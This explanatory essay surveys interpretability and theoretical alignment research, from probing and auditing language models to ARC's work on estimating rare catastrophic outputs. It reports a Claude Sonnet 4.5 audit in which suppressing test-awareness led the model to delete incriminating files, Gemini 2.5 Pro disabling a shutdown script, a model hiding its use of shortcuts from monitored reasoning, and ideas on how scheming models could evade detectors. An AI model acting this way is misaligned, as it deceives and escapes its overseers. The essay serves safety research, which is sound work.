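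Even if a model has learned to deceive people, a probe that reads its activations may still detect what it is hiding, because the model has to represent a secret somehow to act on it. Mallen and colleagues add that a method can be useful without being more accurate than human judges, as long as it makes different mistakes.

Developers could destroy this advantage by training a model until the probe stops flagging it. The model might become honest, or its activations might change so that the probe no longer works. Something similar happened in the training run that Google reported in 2026, where an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning made it discuss shortcuts less openly while it kept taking them. A tool is more likely to remain informative if developers don't use it in training.

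Auditors can also estimate how much to trust a clean result. Before each audit, a separate team could plant secrets in some copies of the model, leave other copies alone, and see which secrets the auditors find. The detection rate would probably overstate how often auditors find secrets that arise naturally in training, which Cywiński and colleagues suspect are harder to find than planted ones. But if the auditors missed most of the planted secrets, the developer would know not to rely on a clean result.

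## What is an incomplete explanation of a neural network worth?

An audit that finds no faults in a model would be much more convincing if the auditors had a complete explanation of the model's computations, but nobody has one for any large model. The incomplete explanations researchers have can expose faults in models and in the tests people rely on, but they can't show that a model has no faults.

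### The full ambition

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer the whole network, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled file. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that researchers can see every parameter of a network and every step of its working, but don't know what the numbers mean. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan "that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

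One likely obstacle is superposition. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron responds to several unrelated things and each concept is spread over many neurons.

Researchers often score an explanation by how well it reproduces the network's average performance, but this score barely reflects rare behaviour. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on testing one of its models, gives the example of a model that inserts a security flaw in about one of every million programs it writes. An explanation that left out the mechanism that inserts the flaw could still be right about the other 999,999 programs.

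The harmful mechanism may not be active while researchers are studying the model. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) quotes Evan Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no need to plan what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may contain no plan for doing so, but might still do it if given the chance. Finding a concept of deception inside a model is also weak evidence that the model is deceptive, because it needs some concept of lying to summarise a crime novel.

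### The 90% benchmark

In August 2023, in comments on Charbel-Raphaël's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that mechanistic interpretability "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful". Greenblatt described success as being able to divide a model into parts, pick one at random, and almost always explain it well enough to account for 90% of the optimisation that training applied to it. Researchers would then combine their explanations to answer questions such as whether the model is deceiving people.

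Explaining 90% of the optimisation is much harder than explaining 90% of the performance. It means, roughly, that researchers could use the explanation to build a model as good as one trained with 90% of the original's computing power. The last 10% of that power improves the model only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing power used in training. A model trained with 90% of the power then has an error only 0.5% higher. An explanation with an error 10% higher than the network's matches a model trained with about 15% of the power.

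Greenblatt applied this reasoning to a well-known study of neurons that detect curves in images. The study explained about half of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, but probably well under 10% of the optimisation. Choosing the parts at random also matters, because researchers had been picking the behaviours that were easiest to explain. Even for those behaviours, their explanations typically performed worse than far smaller models.

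A full explanation would also be very long. Greenblatt guessed that human concepts could make it at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, which would take about five and a half years to read at 100 pages a day.

Meeting the benchmark wouldn't guarantee that a model is safe, because the unexplained 10% could contain something harmful. Greenblatt instead compares bottom-up work with top-down work, which starts with a broad question about the whole model. Greenblatt expects top-down work to be a much simpler way to look for deception unless bottom-up work succeeds almost completely. Researchers can test part of this claim by using both kinds of tool on the same task.

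### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler tool

The sparse autoencoder is a popular tool for untangling superposition. It is a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of "features" and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. If *x* is the list of activations at one point in the model and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the features, then

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …,

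where most of the weights *a* are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for a close match and for using few features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce remains unexplained.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reduced this error. But the team didn't know how much error was acceptable, or what lowering it would let anyone do. Smith, Rajamanoharan and others on the team therefore set a practical test, recognising prompts from users who intend harm. They trained classifiers on one collection of prompts and tested them on other prompts, disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards). They also included innocent requests that contained harmful text, such as a request only to repeat the text in capitals. They hoped that a classifier built from a few meaningful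 features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature was enough to fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse than the raw-activation probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

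Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It too did worse than the probe on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent. In this case, the unexplained part contained something a safety team would want to know. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from a separate project, similarly reports that probes built on sparse autoencoders don't consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions.

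The autoencoders did help in one unplanned way. They exposed irrelevant formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the researchers corrected these before comparing the tools. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concludes from such results that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of, but perform worse than simple tools when researchers already know which concept they want to find.

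### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) why their team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. The autoencoders' error showed no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one component of a network to see what it does, other components may also take over its job and spoil the experiment. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour that researchers could previously only imagine, such as recognising when they are being tested, so there was more to learn from studying them directly.

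The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real safety goal, usually one about future models. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, researchers can try to suppress that behaviour in a current model. If the goal is to understand hidden aims, they can play auditing games. Nanda and colleagues judge a proxy task by whether success at it would convince them that they had made progress on the real goal, and lower reconstruction error did not meet that standard.

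They recommend trying the simplest methods first, even if these don't involve looking inside the model. For example, they investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had explained very little of the network, but enough to distinguish confusion from self-preservation.

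A proxy task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It might score very well on the task but miss any model that deceives people more carefully. Researchers therefore have to keep checking how the task differs from the goal, and replace it if doing well on it no longer indicates progress toward the goal.

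The team still regards ambitious reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but it no longer hopes that interpretability will prove a model safe. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, an earlier essay by Nanda, proposes the more modest aim of raising the chance of catching a misaligned model and making deception riskier for it.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic, which in 2025 examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody had done this for a leading language model before.

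One set of tests consisted of 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% of its responses it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Models rarely do harm after saying this, so the model might have behaved well because it recognized the tests.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with a copy saved earlier in training. Several of the features that grew most on the misalignment tests were for fake or fictional content. One responded most strongly to text containing false statements and made-up terms. On the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so the model's later remarks about being tested couldn't have caused the increase.

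They then tried to suppress the awareness. In one method, they gave the model two sentences, one describing an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and the other an AI having an ordinary conversation. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gave a vector *v*, which represents roughly the difference between a test and real use. As the model worked through a scenario, they replaced its activations *h* at every position with

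*h* − α*v*,

where α sets the strength. If α is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the model produces nonsense. They tried 14 vectors in all, four from pairs of sentences and ten from the autoencoder.

Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. The rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero with some vectors, rose to between 1% and 5% with most of the others, and reached 8–9% at the highest. In one scenario, the model played an AI assistant that had improperly shared its company's techniques with students. Normally it refused to delete the incriminating files. With a vector suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them without discussing whether it should.

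As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the other autoencoder features. The model mentioned testing somewhat less but never misbehaved. This makes it unlikely that any large enough disturbance would have produced the same result.

The effect varied greatly between tests.

| Test | Responses that mentioned testing | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions after suppression |
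|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even at its worst, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the invented temptations and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing explained only part of the improvement. It found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its testers, though it acknowledged that its search for deceptive features was far from conclusive. It suggested that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

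Nanda and colleagues claim too much when they write that the suppression revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8%. The figure is the highest from 14 vectors, and the vectors may have disturbed the model's ethical reasoning as well as its awareness of tests. The true rate could also be higher, since some awareness may have survived. The audit did establish that Anthropic couldn't rely on the 0% result. That was worth knowing before release, and finding it out didn't require anyone to understand how the model recognises a test or why recognition changes its behaviour.

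Nanda also argues that the ambitious research contributed nothing to this result, because the method that worked was a simple subtraction. But by Anthropic's account, the sparse autoencoder provided some of the first evidence that the awareness was growing, as well as ten of the 14 vectors. In a separate set of longer conversations, suppressing its feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of worrying behaviour, as did suppressing at least one other vector. Researchers had developed the autoencoder partly in the hope of decomposing a whole network, and it was useful here even though they had not managed to.

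### Gao's case for complete understanding

Four days after Nanda's talk, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares today's methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each run reveals little, and the programmer may misunderstand the program as a result. A proper debugger lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, and often shows that several assumptions were wrong. A comparable tool for neural networks would be especially useful when a model might be scheming.

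Gao also wants knowledge that will apply to future systems, which may be very different from current ones. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. In the Sonnet audit, for example, nobody knows whether subtracting a vector would suppress a later model's awareness of tests, or only its habit of mentioning them.

Gao cites sparse circuits as evidence of progress. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code and forced most of the models' weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, so researchers have a chance of following all of them.

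For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value and checked that the circuit still worked. Removing the circuit and leaving the rest intact badly damaged performance. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

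A good explanation should also predict behaviour that researchers haven't yet seen. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested inside other lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten units of text, but only 0.05 over forty. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would make the model get the nesting depth wrong, and it did. Long lists had the same effect on ordinary models of similar ability.

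These results are still a long way from Greenblatt's benchmark. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Gao concedes that randomly selected neurons and connections are much harder to understand, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the most capable systems. But the team has had some early success training a sparse model to stand in for an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer.

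*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) narrows one of these gaps by examining single weights instead of hand-picked circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have their own explanation, far more than in ordinary models. This bears directly on Greenblatt's demand for randomly chosen parts. But understanding many weights separately is not the same as understanding what they do together, and size remains a problem. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, still describes going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

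In the same year, advocates of the pragmatic approach could point to the natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions of activations had already helped auditors. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the tool may make up the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. It also argues more broadly that once researchers judge every method by its score on a task, they stop doing work whose only product is understanding.

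### Do pragmatic tools have a ceiling?

A commenter on Gao's essay argued that pragmatic tools are useful only up to a point, because once developers use a tool to decide what to change in a model, they reward models that the tool can't interpret. A deeper explanation might let developers correct a fault at its source, and might be harder for a model to evade.

How soon developers reach the ceiling depends on how they use the tool. Suppose that out of 100 candidate models, 50 are sound, 40 have a fault the tool can detect and 10 have a fault it can't. If developers discard every model the tool flags, 10 of the remaining 60 are faulty, or 17%. If they instead keep all 100 and train the flagged models until the tool no longer flags them, the training might fix 20 and leave the other 20 with a fault the tool can no longer detect. Then 30 of the 100 are faulty, and the tool flags none of them.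 These figures are invented, but they show why it can be better to select models with a tool than to train against it. Selection has a drawback too, since the tool can't detect any of the faults that remain.

If an ambitious explanation covers 90% of a network, training against it could push a fault into the other 10%. The explanation avoids this problem only if it is nearly complete, so partial progress adds little value for training. Its value for diagnosis grows more steadily, because each mechanism that researchers understand is one more place where they can find a fault.

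Another commenter doubted that anyone could reach the threshold, because an AI system absorbs more of the world's detail than any human mind can hold. Looking up only the details that matter for one question wouldn't help, because people would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. If Gao would settle for good but inconclusive arguments, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wanted the work to continue, because it seemed likely to produce new tools and remain relevant to very different AI systems.

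Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. The objection is also weaker if people don't have to read the explanation themselves. A computer could search 200,000 pages in moments, which is why some theorists want explanations that algorithms can use, whether or not people can follow them.

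## Can theoretical alignment research have milestones that are useful by themselves?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants machine-readable explanations of neural networks, perhaps as long as the networks themselves, that an algorithm could use to predict how often a network will do something catastrophic. ARC is a long way from this goal. But in 2025 it adopted a test of whether its predictions are at least as accurate as those from running the network on random inputs. The test can also be applied to much smaller problems and has made progress easier to measure, though none of the results so far makes a deployed AI system safer.

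### Is this output good for the usual reason?

ARC first hoped to use its explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, or checking whether a model's output looks good for the usual reason. In the vault example from its work on latent knowledge, researchers would collect many cases in which the cameras show the diamond and nobody could have tampered with them. They would find an explanation of why the cameras show the diamond, and that explanation would depend on the diamond really being there. If the AI later stole the diamond and faked the video, the cameras would show a diamond for a different reason, and a detector would flag the difference.

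David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that a detector could tell tampering from harmless novelty. Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* gives the example of a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which the AI shoots down with its own swarm. The diamond stays in place, but for a reason that never occurred in the original cases. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar drill would cause false alarms, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish situations. They couldn't settle the question by experiment because nobody had an algorithm to test.

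A detector might also miss a scheming model. The model's good behaviour in training and its later betrayal are both ways to gain power, so in a sense its reason for acting never changes.

ARC's proposed remedy was to delete part of the AI's plan and see what happens. If researchers delete the step in which an honest AI locks the door, the robber takes the diamond and every camera shows an empty vault. If they delete half the steps in which a dishonest AI fakes the cameras, one camera shows a diamond and another doesn't. But an honest AI could also fail this check. If the robber is trying to fake the cameras and the AI is protecting them, deleting half of the AI's actions also makes the cameras disagree. Matolcsi reports that ARC had no solution to this problem.

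ARC also studied an easier version, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answers and the detector has to flag when a fast, untrusted model would depart from them. This makes it clear what counts as an anomaly, but running the slow model would take too long, so the detector would have to find the parts of the fast model that correspond to the slow one's reasoning. Matolcsi finds this hard to imagine even for chess, where a neural network and an exhaustive search may choose the same move by completely different computations.

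By 2026, work on anomaly detection was mostly on hold. In an overview from that year, ARC researcher Matolcsi calls it optional and acknowledges that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. That makes it a poor milestone, because researchers can't tell how much progress they have made. He still had more hope for it than for ARC's other main application, since the attempt might produce techniques that developers could use alongside other safeguards. Roger and colleagues' tests for measurement tampering are an early example, with mixed results.

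### Estimating rare failures

ARC's other application is low-probability estimation, or predicting how often a model will do something too rare to show up in tests. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* considers developers who can run a model 10,000 times and check each output with a catastrophe detector. If they find no catastrophes, they can't tell whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. Over a billion uses, the first rate would mean about 10,000 catastrophes, while the second would probably mean none.

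ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how knowing a system's structure could help. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true. Each is true one time in a million, and researchers know from the structure of the system that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to find this. Researchers who know the structure can estimate each of the three conditions separately with about a million trials, or three million in total.

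This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An explanation of a real network would have to account for every important dependence of this kind, and ARC expects the structures involved to be far more complicated than three separate conditions.

Developers could also use the estimates in training. An algorithm would search for types of input on which a catastrophe seemed relatively likely, and developers would then train the model to lower the estimated probability, even if nobody had seen the model cause a catastrophe. Matolcsi thinks experiments in this direction with much simpler tools could be fairly useful.

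The ambitious version must handle a model that carefully chooses when to misbehave. In an example from ARC's Paul Christiano, a scheming model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a huge number that nobody can yet factor. Any input distribution that researchers construct will give the correct factors an astronomically low probability, so even a perfect estimate of the danger would be too small to affect training.

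### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from a network's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The term has no formal definition. For example, suppose a network accepts about a million different inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Researchers try 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimate would use 1 for the 100 tested inputs and still use 0 for the rest, giving an average of about 0.0001.

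This looks absurd if the network really always outputs 1, but ARC believes that such a striking pattern would have a short explanation, and that the estimator would give the right answer once it was given it. The caution makes sense for a scheming model, since its good behaviour in 100 tests may be little evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling with a similar amount of computation. It uses the following symbols:

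- *M* is the network's architecture and θ its parameters, so *M*_θ is a particular network.
- *c* is the context, which sets the question, and *x* is a random input.
- π is an explanation of the network, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ.
- ε is the tolerance, and a smaller tolerance demands a more accurate estimate.
- *G* is the estimator, which uses θ, π, *c* and ε to predict the network's average output over all *x*.

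According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of parameters has an explanation, for which the estimate is mechanistic and meets two bounds at every tolerance:

- **Time:** *G* runs in time O(Time(*M*_θ)/ε²), which means at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- **Error:** E_*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))].

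Here E is an average over whatever appears in its subscript, and Var is the variance, which measures how much the output varies across inputs. If ε is 0.01, the estimator has roughly the time 10,000 runs would take. Its average squared error must be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance, which is what sampling would achieve with 10,000 runs.

The context *c* keeps the explanation from simply containing the answer, as it could if the estimator had to answer only one question. When the question is chosen at random from a huge number of possibilities, the explanation has no room for all the answers and must capture something about how the network works.

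ARC aims only to match sampling, because some networks contain no pattern to exploit. If a network's average output depends on 1,024 effectively random results, the estimator can do little except check as many of them as time allows. ARC expects trained networks to have much more structure, and hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do far better than sampling on those networks.

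Developers can't use an explanation that nobody can find, so ARC has a more practical version of the principle, in which a second algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation as it goes, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. Monitoring may be essential, because most cryptographers believe that people can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its finished code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were that obscure, researchers would have to record the structure while training was creating it.

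The principle gave ARC a standard it had lacked for deciding whether a method was good enough. Researchers can apply it to one type of problem at a time, and a successful method remains valid even if the general conjecture is false. During 2025, ARC's researchers found methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. They also made progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained.

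### A result for random networks

ARC's clearest result on neural networks so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to each sum. The researchers mainly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They set the weights at random, as developers do before training, and estimated the average output for random inputs that follow a bell curve.

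A single ReLU shows why it may be unnecessary to run the network. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Estimating this average by sampling, with a typical error of 1%, would require more than 20,000 random inputs.

For a whole network, Wu and colleagues use cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants show how much each unit varies and how strongly pairs of units vary together. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The calculation goes as follows:

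1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Use the layer's weights to calculate the cumulants of its weighted sums.
3. Estimate how the ReLU changes these cumulants, using a series of polynomials and dropping the less important terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining hidden layer, then use the final weights to calculate the average output.

This works well for wide random networks because each weighted sum combines many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so its distribution is close to a bell curve and its higher-order cumulants are small enough to ignore. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best algorithm beats sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial functions, and they tested ReLU experimentally.

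In networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

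The results on rare outputs matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in a network with four hidden layers would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For outputs that occurred about once in 570,000 runs, the typical error was under 30% of the true probability. Random sampling with that budget would usually produce no such output. ARC's earlier attempts had been less successful. Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, explained in the talk *Low probability estimation* that methods based on a network's internals had beaten simple sampling. But Matolcsi notes that they did worse than importance sampling, which tries more of the inputs likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for that bias.

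Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The result shows that developers could in principle train directly against a mechanistic estimate, but the larger of the two networks was only 16 units wide.

Trained networks are much harder to analyse. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so a method that drops them may miss the pattern that produces the behaviour. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, which proves the simplest case and then shows that each case implies the next. The missing step is to update the explanation every time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. Christiano conceded in 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

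### Sampling wins at 32 layers

In 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve its methods in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with the competition platform AIcrowd. "White-box" methods use a network's weights, but contestants could also use sampling. The organisers said in ARC's announcement that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The results depended heavily on depth. In the warm-up round, with eight hidden layers, the leading entries seemed to combine ARC's third-order cumulants with small learned networks. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers and kept the width at 256. There, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

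Contestants improved the mechanistic methods. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey written by a participant with help from a language model, describes an estimator that cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77% at 32 layers. The estimator compressed the fourth-order information instead of calculating all of it. Its error was still about eight times that of a rule that ran the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs.

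Another entry combined the two approaches. It calculated an estimate for the ninth layer, compared this with the sampled result, and used the difference to correct the final answer, which reduced the error by about 18%. A partial analysis can therefore be useful well before it can replace sampling, because researchers can use it to correct samples they already have.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of these methods is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* the width and *K* the highest order of cumulant used. The change reduces *L*/*n* from 1/8 to 1/64, so the conjectured bound for third-order cumulants falls by a factor of 8³, or 512. Sampling gains almost nothing, because the compute allowed and the compute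 needed for each run both rise about eightfold.

This was a sensible way to encourage the research ARC wanted, but it also means that a win for cumulants in Phase 2 wouldn't overturn the Phase 1 result. Submissions closed on 17 October. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) set aside separate prizes for new mechanistic ideas and gave less weight to sampling, finely tuned constants and code that nobody can decipher. The separate prizes let ARC reward new ideas even if the highest score comes from a method that teaches it little about trained networks.

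### Which facts need an explanation?

Even a perfect method for random networks would leave open what ARC should try to explain in a trained one. Matolcsi worried most about empirical regularities, which are facts that a model learns from its data and that nothing inside the model can explain. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words often appeared together in its training text. The pattern comes from American history, so an explanation of the network has to accept it as a brute fact. But if researchers also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, they would overlook the danger they were looking for.

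It is difficult to decide which deeper explanations an algorithm should look for. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. The algorithm might use up its computing time rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything related to deception. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for directing the search to the right places.

Matolcsi therefore became very sceptical of the full agenda, but thought there was a decent chance that it would produce some useful empirical technique, as mechanistic interpretability had produced sparse autoencoders. Matolcsi argued that if ARC produced only that, people should judge the result by the same standards as other interpretability research and not think less of it because ARC had planned to do more.

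Hilton thought the best argument for ARC's work was that it might produce a general mathematical framework for explanations, developed well enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Hilton considered this intermediate goal a better argument than either the complete plan or the chance of a lucky by-product. Like a complete account of how a network works, such a framework would probably be useful for something, even if ARC's current ideas for using it failed.

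Matolcsi asked for an example of such a framework that would have many applications without solving the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing this with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid the problem, because any model that poses a realistic alignment problem will have learned from real-world data. They found one possible exception, estimating the chance of a mathematically defined catastrophe on mathematically defined inputs, but didn't consider it especially compelling. Hilton still preferred to develop the framework first, since this should make the remaining problem more concrete, but agreed that ARC should work on both to some extent.

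Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from outside it. In chess, for instance, researchers should be able to calculate how much losing the queen reduces a program's chance of winning, rather than take the queen's value as given. The calculation should be more accurate than an estimate from playing out a set of games.

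This removes the need to choose which parts of the network to explain. The explanation would cover all the structure that training had created, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by using more computing time. For facts about the outside world, ARC would prefer the simplest ones from which it could derive the model's performance, such as "Obama follows Barack". The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would look for simpler facts that explain it.

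Christiano's answer is clearer than the position Matolcsi criticised, but it makes the agenda more ambitious. Researchers also can't test the proposal about real-world data until they can explain networks in closed environments such as board games. For now, the proposal is a reason to continue the work, but it doesn't show that the plan works.

One suggested series of milestones starts with predicting the outcome of random chess games from a given position more accurately than by playing them out. Researchers could then try to explain why the network in a strong chess program evaluates positions so well. Christiano thinks this would be perhaps halfway to explaining a large language model. Explaining the network wouldn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI system, but failing to explain it would be informative, because in chess ARC couldn't blame the failure on an unknown fact about the outside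 world.

### Christiano's odds

The case for Christiano's return to lead ARC in 2026 rested on two bets. One is that every computational pattern has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern, and Christiano gives this less than even odds.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. Including smaller ways the research could help, Christiano expects ARC's next few years of work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Christiano justifies the gamble by arguing that several similarly promising projects could together reduce the risk much more. ARC's research is also a backup in case existing alignment methods stop working.

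These are the judgements of one person, who runs the project, and Matolcsi would give the ambitious plan much lower odds. But on these numbers, little of the expected benefit depends on a theory that is useful at every stage. If the whole 0.4 percentage point reduction came from the 10% chance of full success, ARC's contribution in that case would have to average four percentage points.

Christiano also thinks there is a significant chance that, if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC is prepared to abandon methods that don't scale as well as training itself. This makes its milestones useful beyond their safety benefits, because a clear failure in 2027 would free the researchers to do something else, whereas a vaguer agenda might occupy them for years. This depends on ARC recognising the failure, and the contest shows how it could miss it, since researchers can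 always respond to a disappointing result by choosing a wider or shallower network.

### What could a developer use today?

A company preparing to release a language model can do very little with the wide-network result. The company's model has trained weights, a more complicated architecture, and text inputs that no simple formula describes. The company would also need a catastrophe detector that works on the model's outputs. The code is public and its limits are unusually well documented, but the method has no safety benefit for such a company unless someone extends it to trained networks.

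The matching sampling principle mainly helps researchers choose problems and compare methods. The contest does too, although its combination of analysis and sampling might also help people who already run many tests. Developers could experiment sooner with simple versions of ARC's safety applications, such as training against a rough estimate of how often a model misbehaves. Matolcsi also supports randomly disturbing a model's internal activity to see whether signs of deception appear, which developers can try without any theory of explanation.

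The nearest theoretical milestone with some standalone value would probably be a reliable estimation method for small trained networks in a precisely described setting. For example, engineers using a network to control a machine in a simulator might want to know how often the machine will exceed a safe speed. They could specify the inputs and the failure exactly, which avoids the problem of empirical regularities, and a good mechanistic estimate could reveal a fault that millions of simulated runs had missed. The estimate would apply only to the simulator, and it would give weaker assurance than a safety proof because ARC's error bounds are averages and don't guarantee a correct answer for any particular network.

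## What would emulating part of a brain contribute to AI safety?

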